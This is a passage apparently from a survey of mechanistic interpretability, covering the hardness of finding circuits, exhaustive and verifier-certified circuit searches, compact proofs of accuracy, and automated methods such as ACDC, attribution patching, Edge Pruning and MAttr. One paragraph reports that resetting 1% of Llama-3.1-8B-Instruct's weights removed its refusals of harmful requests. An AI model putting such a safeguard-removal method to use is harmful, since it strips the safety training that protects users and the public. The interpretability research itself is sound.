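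Robustness checks are more promising. The auditor has a list of suspect neurons and wants to know whether removing any k of them would change the output. This problem is coNP-complete, so a counterexample is quick to check but may be slow to find. If the list is short, though, the auditor can try every subset. On a small network, a computer could do this for 26 suspects, the number of IOI heads, but 60 suspects have about 10¹⁸ subsets. To get an answer for every possible input, the auditor also needs the network to have few input neurons.

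### Circuits with one breaking point

A neuron is a breaking point if removing it from a circuit stops the circuit from reproducing the behaviour. In a minimal circuit, every neuron is a breaking point. Adolfi and colleagues found that the problem becomes easy if the auditor asks for only one known breaking point and sets no limit on the circuit's size. They call the result a quasi-minimal circuit, and give a fast method for finding one:

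1. Put the neurons in any order and plan to delete them one after another. The output is correct before any deletions and wrong after all of them.
2. Test the network with the first half deleted.
3. If the output is still correct, look for the breaking point further along the order. If it is wrong, look earlier.
4. Keep halving the range until two neighbouring networks remain, one that works and one that fails. The working network is the circuit, and the one neuron that separates them is the breaking point.

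For a model with 350,208 neurons, the most of any model in Li and Subramani's study, this would take about 19 tests. A similar method works for patching.

The circuit may contain any number of useless neurons. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate this with a toy network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Component v₁ outputs x₂, while v₂ and v₃ both output x₁. Components v₄ and v₅ both output 1 if the inputs differ, and v₆ always outputs 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components do. Since v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, its output is always x₂. Four circuits reproduce it, with increasingly strong guarantees:

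| Guarantee | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit |
| Locally minimal | v₁, v₂, v₃ | Removing any single component breaks it |
| Subset-minimal | v₂, v₄ | Removing any group of components breaks it |
| Cardinally minimal | v₁ | No smaller circuit works |

The auditor cannot remove any single component from the locally minimal circuit without breaking it, but could remove v₂ and v₃ together. Nothing can be removed from the subset-minimal circuit, even in groups, yet it leaves out v₁, the simplest explanation.

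Stronger guarantees also need more tests. Hadad and colleagues show that the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of parts for quasi-minimality and with the square of the number of parts for local minimality. For GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges, that would be about 15 tests to find a quasi-minimal circuit and up to about 500 million to find a locally minimal one.

Adolfi and colleagues use quasi-minimality to explain the mixed record of greedy methods, which delete one component at a time as long as the behaviour survives. These methods run in polynomial time, so they are unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but they are well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Hadad and colleagues proved that a single greedy pass visits a quasi-minimal circuit and that repeated passes end in a locally minimal one. *LAWFUL* (2026) describes a greedy method that tries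 eight random deletion orders and keeps the smallest result. The paper acknowledges that this guarantees only that no single component added at the latest stage can be removed, and that larger groups may still be superfluous.

An auditor who settles for a quasi-minimal circuit knows that it suffices on the tested inputs and that one of its neurons is indispensable. The other neurons may do nothing, so an explanation that gives each one a role could be partly wrong. Removing the indispensable neuron breaks the circuit when it runs alone, but the full model may still produce the same output by another pathway, so this isn't a reliable way to turn off the behavior.

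### Do the results apply to real models?

The hardness results depend on unproved conjectures. If P = NP, finding small circuits would take polynomial time for both local and global faithfulness, although the polynomial might still be too large to be practical. Theorists don't yet have a viable approach to settling whether P = NP, according to *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity blog, June 2026). An auditor can reasonably plan on P ≠ NP.

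A bigger limitation is that Adolfi and colleagues studied MLPs. Their results bear on searches for individual neurons inside a transformer's MLP blocks, but they don't show how hard it is to find a circuit of attention heads. The closest results for transformers concern checking a model instead of finding circuits in it. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies simplified transformers in which each head attends to exactly one position. It proves that checking whether two of them accept the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete, and therefore intractable even if P = NP. Comparing a circuit with its model on every possible prompt is a check of this kind. However, the proof allows texts of any length, and some of the transformers it constructs accept only texts far longer than any real model could read.

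*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) reports that for some idealised transformers, no algorithm can always determine whether some input would produce a given result. With the fixed-width arithmetic of real computers, an algorithm exists but may be extremely slow. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) shows that bounding the output of even one attention head is NP-hard with just two tokens if the query and a key can both vary. If the query is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for several common ways of specifying how the tokens may vary. The difficulty comes from multiplying queries by keys, the same step that forced Elhage and colleagues to freeze the attention patterns in their path expansion.

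The definition of a sufficient circuit is also stricter than most researchers need. It requires exactly the same output as the model, whereas Wang and colleagues accepted a circuit that recovered 87% of the model's performance. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that their use of yes-or-no outputs is a major source of hardness, but they leave approximate outputs to future work. A search that tolerated small errors might be easier.

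The most serious objection is that NP-hardness describes the worst case. It means that no algorithm is fast on every network, and the proofs use networks built only to encode puzzles like the clique problem. Training may never produce similar networks. SAT, for example, is NP-complete, but solvers handle many practical formulas.

Adolfi and colleagues reply that researchers know too little about trained networks to assume that finding circuits in them is easy, so the worst case is the right place to start. They accept that real networks might have helpful structure, but think the evidence so far is against it. Existing search methods often disagree with one another and return circuits that are unfaithful or contain superfluous parts. This evidence is weaker than their proofs, because a crude method can perform badly on an easy problem. An average-case analysis would provide better evidence,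 but it would require a realistic description of trained weights, and they leave it to future work.

Redundancy is one kind of structure that could help, because a rough search is more likely to find a sufficient circuit if the model has many of them. But each circuit is a competing explanation of the same behaviour, and the auditor has no obvious way to choose between them.

Other kinds of structure help without this drawback. The digit classifier that Simas studied was a decision tree, which divides the possible images into regions and makes one prediction for each. He could compare whole regions, so he reached a conclusion about all 4.3 billion combinations without testing each one. For an arbitrary logical circuit, checking whether even one input can be removed is coNP-complete. Simas adds that finding useful structure and proving that it exists takes extra work.

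## Small networks that have been audited completely

Worst-case hardness matters less when the network is tiny. If a network has only a handful of neurons, a computer can test every circuit in it. If it has a few dozen components or a single layer of attention, a computer can sometimes prove what it will do on every input in a range. Researchers have tried both, and their attempts show how much work a complete audit takes and how much an auditor learns from one.

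### Trying every circuit

XOR is a logic function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network that computes XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to choose which connections to keep. A laptop can run every resulting subnetwork on all four possible input pairs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) reports searches of this kind on networks small enough to list every candidate explanation.

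One way to explain a network is to find a circuit that reproduces its behaviour and then work out what each neuron in the circuit computes. In a tiny XOR network, 85 different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly. A neuron can stand for a logic gate such as AND or OR, and on average about 536 assignments of gates fitted each circuit, giving roughly 45,500 complete explanations. Another way is to start from an algorithm, such as "A or B, but not both", and look for places in the network whose activations behave like its steps. This gave 159 perfect matches. A better search method wouldn't reduce these numbers, because the search was exhaustive.

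Wider networks had more valid circuits, and networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer. An experiment with handwritten digits found 3,209 valid circuits. Language models are far wider than these networks but also perform far more tasks. These differences would have opposite effects, so it's hard to guess how ambiguous their circuits are.

Any of the 85 circuits gives the network's answer on all four inputs, so the ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting those answers. But it does matter to an auditor who wants to disable a behaviour, because they have to know which parts of the network produce it. It also matters to an auditor who wants to know how the network will handle unfamiliar inputs, because the circuits may give different answers on them.

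A series of blog posts from 2026 tried to break such ties with stricter tests. Their network also computes XOR, but it has only two neurons in each hidden layer, so it has ten connections and 1,024 possible subcircuits. Comparing outputs produced two leading candidates, #34 and #44, but couldn't determine which was the better explanation, according to *poking and editing the circuits*.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes patching tests for circuits. Each test uses a clean run and a corrupted run on a different input. Copying the circuit's clean activations into the corrupted run should restore the clean answer, and copying its corrupted activations into the clean run should destroy it. Several circuits passed both tests perfectly, but making the same swaps for everything outside the circuit revealed more. If the rest of the network can restore the answer by itself, the circuit is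 missing something. If corrupting the rest destroys the answer, the circuit depends on parts that it leaves out. Circuit #34 scored higher than all the others on these tests.

That settled which neurons to include, but not how to connect them. Several wirings of #34's neurons scored the same on every test, and some of them weren't subsets of one another.

### Certifying a circuit over a range of inputs

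XOR has only four inputs, but nobody can test every image because pixels can vary continuously. Hadad and colleagues instead used a neural network verifier, a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a forbidden kind of output, and checks whether any input in the range produces that output. Verifiers can answer exactly for networks built from simple functions like max(0, x). In practice, they usually compute only bounds on each neuron's output, which is faster but sometimes fails to confirm a true property.

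A verifier checks one network, but testing a circuit's faithfulness requires comparing it with the model. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the model and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, which they call a siamese encoding. Both halves receive the same image, and the copy holds every neuron outside the circuit at a constant value. The verifier then checks whether any image in the range can make the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance.

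They also built a version for patching, in which the halves receive different images. The neurons outside the circuit take the values they would have in the full model on the second image. A circuit that passes is faithful under every patch the range allows, not just when the auditor patches in zeros or averages.

A greedy search for circuits deleted one component at a time. One version tested each deletion on sampled inputs, and the other used the verifier. The components were neurons in the digit classifier. In the other networks, they were convolutional filters, which are small pattern detectors.

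| Images | Sampled circuits that held over the whole range | Seconds per sampled circuit | Seconds per certified circuit | Average size, sampled and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 | 2,971 | 16.5 and 19.2 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 | 991 | 28.9 and 29.6 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 | 612 | 12.6 and 15.8 |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 | 180 | 5.8 and 6.8 |

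All the certified circuits held, which was guaranteed because the search only accepts deletions that the verifier confirms. The sampled circuits failed in more than half of cases on every dataset, although on average they were at most about three components smaller than the certified ones. The certified circuits took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long to find. In the patching tests, circuits found with zeros or averages held in 33% to 63% of cases, and certified ones took between 176 and about 5,400 seconds each to find.

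The "whole range" covered by the certificates includes only images that differ slightly from those in a given set, so a certified circuit could still fail on an ordinary photograph that isn't close to any image in that set.

The greedy search can still get stuck at a locally minimal circuit. In Hadad and colleagues' toy network, it can stop at v₁, v₂ and v₃ even though v₁ works by itself, because v₁ stops working when v₂ is added. Hadad and colleagues proved that the search can't get stuck this way if adding components never breaks a working circuit. Requiring both kinds of certificate together guarantees that property, under some conditions on the two ranges. A single pass of deletions then ends in a subset-minimal circuit.

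The smallest possible circuit, called the cardinally minimal one, is harder to find. Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of components that every faithful circuit must draw at least one member from. If {a, b} and {c, d} are both blocking sets, no faithful circuit can have fewer than two components. The smallest selection that includes a member of every blocking set is the smallest circuit. Finding that selection is also NP-complete, but existing solvers often handle the problem well. The experiments only looked for blocking sets of up to three components, which gives a lower bound on the circuit's size. In some runs, the ordinary search found a circuit of exactly that size, which proves that no smaller one exists. Auditors can evidently find optimal circuits in networks this small, even though the problem is NP-hard.

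### Proving how accurate a model is

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove claims about a model's performance on all its inputs, using their knowledge of its mechanism to shorten the proofs. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer, one attention head, no MLP block and 8,320 weights. On average, the models answered 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs correctly.

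The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer and copies whatever it attends to, so the output is usually the largest number.

Each proof combines a calculation with a theorem that the calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this architecture. Running the calculation on a particular model's weights therefore gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that model. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

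| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ (1.4 × 10¹⁴) | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Check pairs, with a careful treatment of sums | 2²¹ (2.1 million) | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, without it | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Check pairs, simplify the direct path, bound the error carefully | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| Check pairs, simplify the direct path, bound the error crudely | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

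The step from the first row to the second makes the proof four million times shorter but lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. It works because the model has only three paths: one determines where the head attends, one determines what it copies, and one goes directly from input to output. Gross and colleagues proved that if such a model is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. The next step makes the proof another 16 times shorter but lowers the guarantee to 70.2%.

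Understanding a model can help an auditor bound a sum more accurately. Suppose the lead of the correct answer is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and checking every combination of x, y and z would take too long. The auditor can add the smallest value of f to the smallest value of g, but the total may be too low because the two minima may occur at different values of y. If g hardly depends on z, the auditor can remove most of this error by first moving the average of g for each y into the first term. Someone has to study the model to learn that g hardly depends on z.

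A proof has to allow for the worst possible behavior from any part of the model that nobody understands. In these models, the matrix that determines attention has one simple pattern about 620 times as strong as the next, so the rest barely matters. But this matrix is a product of smaller ones, and multiplying them out takes time. If the auditor instead simplifies each smaller matrix separately, each simplification introduces a small error, and the bound has to cover the worst way those errors could combine. That bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless.

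A hundred unexplained terms of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but in the worst case they add up to 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in a network. If they are right, better interpretability wouldn't remove the problem.

Proofs can also help researchers choose between competing explanations, and the XOR networks had many. Among proofs of the same type, Gross and colleagues found tighter guarantees for the models that fitted the simple pattern better. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies the idea to networks that learned to combine rearrangements of four or five objects. Earlier researchers had explained these networks in different ways, and a more complete explanation led to shorter proofs of tighter bounds.

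### From toy models to a language model

People had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how an auditor could, in principle, generate one automatically from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that represents the activations of many layers together as a few active features. The proof tracks these features from layer to layer and bounds the error at each one. Each layer's bound is the previous layer's bound times the most the layer could magnify an error, plus any new error the layer introduces.

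The bound from this recursion can grow quickly with depth. If each layer can at most double an error and adds 0.01 of its own, the bound after 12 layers is about 41, even if the real errors mostly cancel. The paper's main test case was a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories, about 4,000 times the size of the models Gross and colleagues studied. The method gave meaningful bounds for a single MLP layer, but those for the whole model were vacuous, meaning true but useless, like a guarantee of at least 0% accuracy.

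Part of the error arises when several features act on the same neuron, because the proof keeps only the strongest and treats the rest as noise. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the total on average. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on mixing raised this share to 80%, but also increased reconstruction error by 20%. The trade-off is encouraging, but the paper fully develops this measure only for MLP layers and makes just a first attempt for attention.

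### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund Gross and colleagues' project, is pursuing a weaker kind of guarantee. Its researchers estimate a model's behaviour from its weights, without running the model on examples. Unlike in a proof, they can treat unexplained terms as unrelated to one another, so that the terms mostly cancel.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested this on MLPs with random weights. From the input distribution, they calculate the averages and correlations of the first layer's neurons, then use those to calculate the next layer's, and so on to the output. For networks 256 neurons wide, their best methods beat random sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed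 versions did worse than sampling, although the theory predicts that they would beat it again in a wider network.

The advantage was greatest for rare events, which are also the hardest for ordinary testing. The method estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%, using about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. Those samples would almost certainly have included no such event.

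These networks had random weights, however, and training creates structure that makes the assumption of unrelated terms fail. Wu and colleagues leave trained networks as an open problem. ARC hopes to handle them by watching training and recording each structure as it forms. The reason for doing this during training comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient analysis of the finished code can reveal more than its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, studying them after training would be hopeless. Ordinary training doesn't scramble weights deliberately, but ARC wants methods that would work even against an adversary.

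ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes explanations that an algorithm would read. They may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so the result might not look much like an audit report.

### Where the size limit stands

Researchers have fully understood only very small trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, contains models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest that its researchers studied in depth has 432, and they failed to fully understand it.

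Both are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons at each step. Their task is to give the position of the second-largest number. A 10-parameter version that reads only two numbers can be fully understood. The plane of possible inputs divides into a few regions, and the output follows a simple linear formula in each. By checking the regions one at a time, ARC predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

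The number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The 432-parameter model has 16 hidden neurons and reads ten numbers, so there are 2¹⁶⁰ conceivable on-off patterns, though most can't occur. ARC's researchers looked for structure instead of checking each pattern, and worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One neuron stores the largest number seen before the latest. They extended the idea to build a model by hand that gets 99% of cases right, compared with 95.3% for the trained model. This showed one way a network could do the task, but they couldn't match most of the trained model's neurons to their design, so they hadn't explained how the trained model works.

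Parameter counts are a poor guide to what an auditor can handle. Gross and colleagues proved a useful bound for models with 8,320 weights, while ARC failed to fully understand a recurrent network with 432. ARC's standard for full understanding is much stricter. An explanation must make the model's accuracy unsurprising without relying on a long list of separate checks, whereas a proof of 95% accuracy can leave plenty unexplained. The architecture also matters. The larger models apply one mechanism once, to all 64 numbers alike, while the recurrent network feeds its output back into itself ten times.

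Much of this work was manual, and AI systems may speed it up. In his 2026 essay *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes that language models can increasingly automate its technical work. He still gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. ARC's plan depends on explanations not being much harder to find than the behaviours they explain, which he thinks is less likely than not.

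### Why the costs don't extrapolate

For exhaustive enumeration, at least, the computation an audit requires clearly grows too fast for the method to work on a large model. It becomes impractical after only small increases in network size. Adding one neuron to each hidden layer of the 18-connection XOR network gives it 28 connections and multiplies the number of subcircuits by 1,024.

The time needed to certify circuits in larger networks is harder to project. The number of verifier calls in a single pass grows only in proportion to the number of components, but the time for each call depends on the network, the range of inputs and how tight the verifier's bounds are. Hadad and colleagues' timings come from small vision models, and they acknowledge that current verifiers remain limited on state-of-the-art ones.

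How quickly the computation needed for a compact proof grows depends on how much the auditor understands. If the models had to find the largest of ten numbers instead of four, running every input would take about 170 billion times as many operations, while the proof that checks combinations of three would take only about six times as many. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and its limit of 1,024 tokens per input, the same formula gives around 10²⁰ steps, which is well within reach of a large computing cluster. But there is no theorem to support such a proof for GPT-2. The theorem that Gross and colleagues proved relies on the model having a single attention layer and no MLP blocks, and on a task in which only the largest number matters.

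A proof also needs a mathematical statement to prove. "Outputs the largest of four numbers" is easy to define, and so is the full list of inputs. ARC says its plan still lacks a precise definition of good behaviour and a way to handle real prompts, whose distribution researchers know only from examples.

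## Automated search over connections and paths

A language model with n edges has 2ⁿ possible circuits, too many to test, so automated methods score its parts instead. Ranking the edges takes only n scores, and a program can then keep the highest-scoring edges or delete the lowest-scoring ones. This is fast, but it assumes that an edge's score in one situation predicts its importance in others. The methods differ mainly in how they compute the scores, which determines how large a model they can handle and what they miss.

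### Testing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, automated the patching that Wang and colleagues had done by hand for the IOI circuit. It needs a set of prompts and a corrupted partner for each, such as the same sentence with different names. The search then works backwards from the output:

1. Take an edge and replace the value it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt.
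2. Run the model and measure how far the output has moved.
3. If the change is below a chosen threshold, delete the edge for good by leaving the replacement in place. Otherwise, restore the edge.
4. Go on to the next edge, until the search reaches the input.

Each edge requires one forward pass, meaning one run of the model. That comes to 32,491 passes for GPT-2 small and about 3.9 million for CodeLlama-13B, which would take 45 days at one pass per second. Bhaskar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that ACDC couldn't handle more than a few hundred examples or models with billions of parameters. However, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) list ACDC among the methods they have tested on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They still say it takes substantially more computation than the alternatives. Most researchers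 now use it as a baseline.

ACDC measures the effects of edges directly instead of estimating them. But its search is greedy and never reconsiders a deletion, so its result can depend on the order in which it tests the edges.

### Estimating every edge at once

Attribution patching replaces most of these runs with a gradient. Multiplying the gradient at a component by the difference in its activation between the two prompts gives an estimate of what patching would do:

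estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

One forward pass on each prompt supplies the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every component. This saves a great deal of computation for small units like neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give the example of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, which has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching them one per second would take about 85 years. The largest model they actually tested was Pythia-12B.

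Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to edges. It scores each edge by multiplying the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input, so two forward passes and one backward pass are also enough to score all 3.9 million edges of CodeLlama-13B.

The estimate assumes that the output responds to a large change at the same rate as to a tiny one. This assumption can fail badly in attention heads. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and its weight on one of them is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is that token's lead in the matching score. On the clean prompt s is 5, so the token gets 99.3% of the attention. On the corrupted prompt s is −5, and it gets 0.7%. Patching would shift the weight by 98.7 percentage points. But the curve is almost flat at s = 5, so the gradient there predicts a shift of only 6.6 points.

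EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this error by averaging gradients from several points between the corrupted and clean values. With five points (s = −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5), the average slope is 0.098 and the predicted shift is 98.0 points. Each point requires one forward and one backward pass.

Seth and colleagues recommend EAP-IG as the default in their toolkit, which also includes EAP-GP. EAP-GP chooses the intermediate points by following the model's gradients and takes about twice as much compute. Another recent variant, RelP, keeps EAP's formula but changes the rules for calculating gradients. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP works well for edges between heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1.

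### The false negatives behind AtP*

A researcher can catch false positives from attribution patching by running activation patching on the highest-scoring components. False negatives are more dangerous because nobody goes back to check the low-scoring components. Kramár and colleagues designed AtP* to correct two kinds of false negative.

One kind of error comes from flat regions like the one in the attention example, and mostly affects queries and keys. AtP* recalculates the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key, then uses gradients for the rest of the model. In the example, it would capture the full shift of 98.7 points before making any approximation. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

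The other kind comes from effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the correct answer's score by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through a later layer. Its true effect is then 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimate becomes 5 − 4.995 = 0.005, and the component looks a hundred times less important than it is.

To break up such cancellations, AtP* runs the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In a 12-layer model, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 5. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.005. The method divides the total by 11, because one of the 12 runs removes the component's own output, so the estimate is 0.46. Its closeness to 0.5 is a coincidence, but the component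 would no longer be near the bottom of the list.

In the case that Kramár and colleagues plotted for Pythia-12B, the attention correction removed most of the false negatives. The repeated backward passes removed a few more, including some MLP neurons. Of the three most striking of these, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so something other than cancellation must have caused the false negative.

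Kramár and colleagues also give a way to estimate what AtP* still misses. The researcher sets aside the highest-scoring components and patches random groups of the rest. If none of the groups has much effect, that puts a statistical limit on how large an undetected effect is likely to be. This gives auditors some information about the components nobody tested individually, although the limit applies only to the prompts in the sample.

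### Learning which edges to keep

EAP scores each edge as if all the others were present, but in a circuit most of them are missing. Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning instead uses training to select the edges together. It freezes the model's weights and gives every edge a mask, a number between 0 and 1. The receiving component gets the clean value when the mask is 1, the corrupted value when it is 0, and a mixture in between. Training adjusts the masks to keep the output close to the full model's while bringing as many masks as possible to zero. After training, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1.

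The number of passes depends on the number of training steps, not directly on the number of edges. Edge Pruning handled 100,000 IOI examples faster than earlier methods. On a version of IOI with several sentence templates, its circuit had 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method's and was just as faithful. It also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, so its results could be checked against the correct circuits, which are usually unknown.

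Bhaskar and colleagues ran their largest test on CodeLlama-13B, which had to evaluate expressions like "((not not True) and False) or True". They found one circuit for prompts with instructions and another for prompts with worked examples. Each circuit matched the full model's performance with less than 0.04% of its edges. The larger circuit contained 62.7% of the smaller one's edges.

0.04% of 3.88 million edges is still about 1,550, though, and Bhaskar and colleagues could explain only fragments. One fragment consists of two attention heads. The earlier head attends from an "and" or "or" to the expression before it, and the later head attends from the next value back to that operator, so together they seem to compute the result. The same attention pattern appears even when the first expression is a long bracketed one that the model may not have evaluated yet. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest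 that the model predicts the expression's value and checks it later, but they haven't confirmed this.

Mask training can be unstable, and a researcher who wants circuits of several sizes normally has to repeat it for each size. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, avoid the repetition with a method they call MAttr. It learns one ranking of all the parts, from which the researcher can cut a circuit of any size:

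1. Give every part a score of zero.
2. Pick a random budget k, anywhere from one part to all but one.
3. Turn the scores into masks that add up to k. With scores of 2, 0 and −2 and a budget of 1, the masks are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04.
4. Run the model with those masks, then adjust the scores to improve the output.
5. Repeat with a new budget and a new pair of prompts.

A part's mask value never falls as the budget grows, so the larger circuits contain the smaller ones. Sweeping over sizes with two older mask methods took about 50 times as much compute.

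Arora and colleagues also used MAttr on weights instead of activations. They found that resetting 1% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to their values before fine-tuning stopped the model from refusing harmful requests but preserved its other abilities. This result is more practical for safety than another IOI circuit because it locates a behaviour that developers deliberately trained into the model.

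### The MIB benchmark

Researchers used to test each new method on their own choice of tasks, which made methods hard to compare. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which has one track for finding circuits and another for finding the variables a model represents. The circuit track uses 12 combinations of four models (GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B) and six tasks (IOI, addition, subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions, and two sets of science questions).

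A method submits a ranking of edges or components. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, then 0.2%, and so on up to 100%, and replaces everything else with values from the corrupted prompt. For each size it calculates

faithfulness = (circuit's score − baseline) / (full model's score − baseline)

where the score is the correct answer's lead over the alternative, and the baseline is the score when the whole model has corrupted values. A faithfulness of 1 matches the full model. One summary measure, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so higher is better. The other, CMD, is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better.

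*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable scores both worked particularly well in a competition on the benchmark. For example, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues tried averaging the scores that different methods gave to each edge, or taking the lowest or highest (*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, 2025).

MAttr has since taken first place on the official leaderboard. In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A score of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favoured the correct answer more than five times as strongly as the model itself. A circuit can do this by leaving out components that suppress the correct answer, like the Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit. But an auditor trying to predict the model's behaviour would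 want those components included.

Arora and colleagues discuss this flaw and another. CPR measures circuit size on a linear scale, so circuits with at most 1% of the parts, the only ones a person might be able to read, determine less than 1% of the area. A random ranking scores about 0.25 because the largest circuits contain nearly all the parts. They therefore propose a measure called compactness, which uses a logarithmic scale and counts how often the circuit favors the correct answer. MAttr ranks first or close to first on this measure too.

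*Slaying the Hydra* (2026), published a month later, introduces a competitor called JuntaLearner and finds that MAttr's higher CPR comes mostly from overshooting the full model. The comparison used circuits of whole components, not edges. Over the 12 combinations, JuntaLearner's CMD averaged about 0.24 and MAttr's about 0.92, where 0 is perfect. MAttr is therefore better for finding the parts that promote an answer, but JuntaLearner is much better for reproducing what the model does.

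Arora and colleagues found that the rankings from MAttr and the weaker gradient methods mostly agreed on attention heads but clearly disagreed on MLP blocks, which the IOI study had left unexplained.

### Path patching

Ranking edges doesn't show which ones work together. A head may receive one signal from an early layer and send a different one to the output, and both edges would score highly even if no information travelled from that layer through the head to the output. Some researchers therefore score whole paths.

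The approach began with the path patching that Wang and colleagues used on IOI, where each connection took four forward passes to test. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths from input to output. They use the tree view of the model, in which every path has its own copy of the input. For a model with two blocks, f₁ and f₂, the output is

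x₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂ + f₁(x₃))

All four inputs are normally the same. To test the path through both blocks, the researcher changes only x₃. To test the claim that a set of paths explains a behaviour, the researcher gives those paths the real text and all the others a different text. If the claim is right, the output shouldn't change.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on the standard account of induction heads, in a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP blocks. According to that account, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence of a word through a previous-token head, and gets everything else directly from the tokens. The account scored 28.2% on a scale where 0% is no better than ignoring the induction heads and 100% reproduces the model's error on every token. Adding paths in which first-layer heads pass on information about the token they are processing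 raised the score to 48.6%, which suggests that the standard account described a real mechanism but left out much of its input.

Path patching does not require listing all the paths, because it tests them in two groups, those in the hypothesis and the rest. But a person still has to come up with the hypothesis, and later methods try to automate this step.

### Growing paths backwards from the output

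*IPE* (Isolating Path Effects; Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) presents a search that builds paths one edge at a time. To measure the effect of a path a → b → c, the search removes a's output from b's input, recalculates b, and passes only the resulting change on to c. It recalculates c in the same way and adds the final change to the model's output. It reruns only the components on the path and leaves everything else unchanged.

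The search starts at the output and looks at every component that feeds it directly. If removing a component's direct contribution changes the output by at least a chosen threshold, the search tries every earlier component that could feed it, and so on back to the input. If the change is smaller, the search drops that partial path and skips every longer path that ends with it, so it doesn't have to list every possible path.

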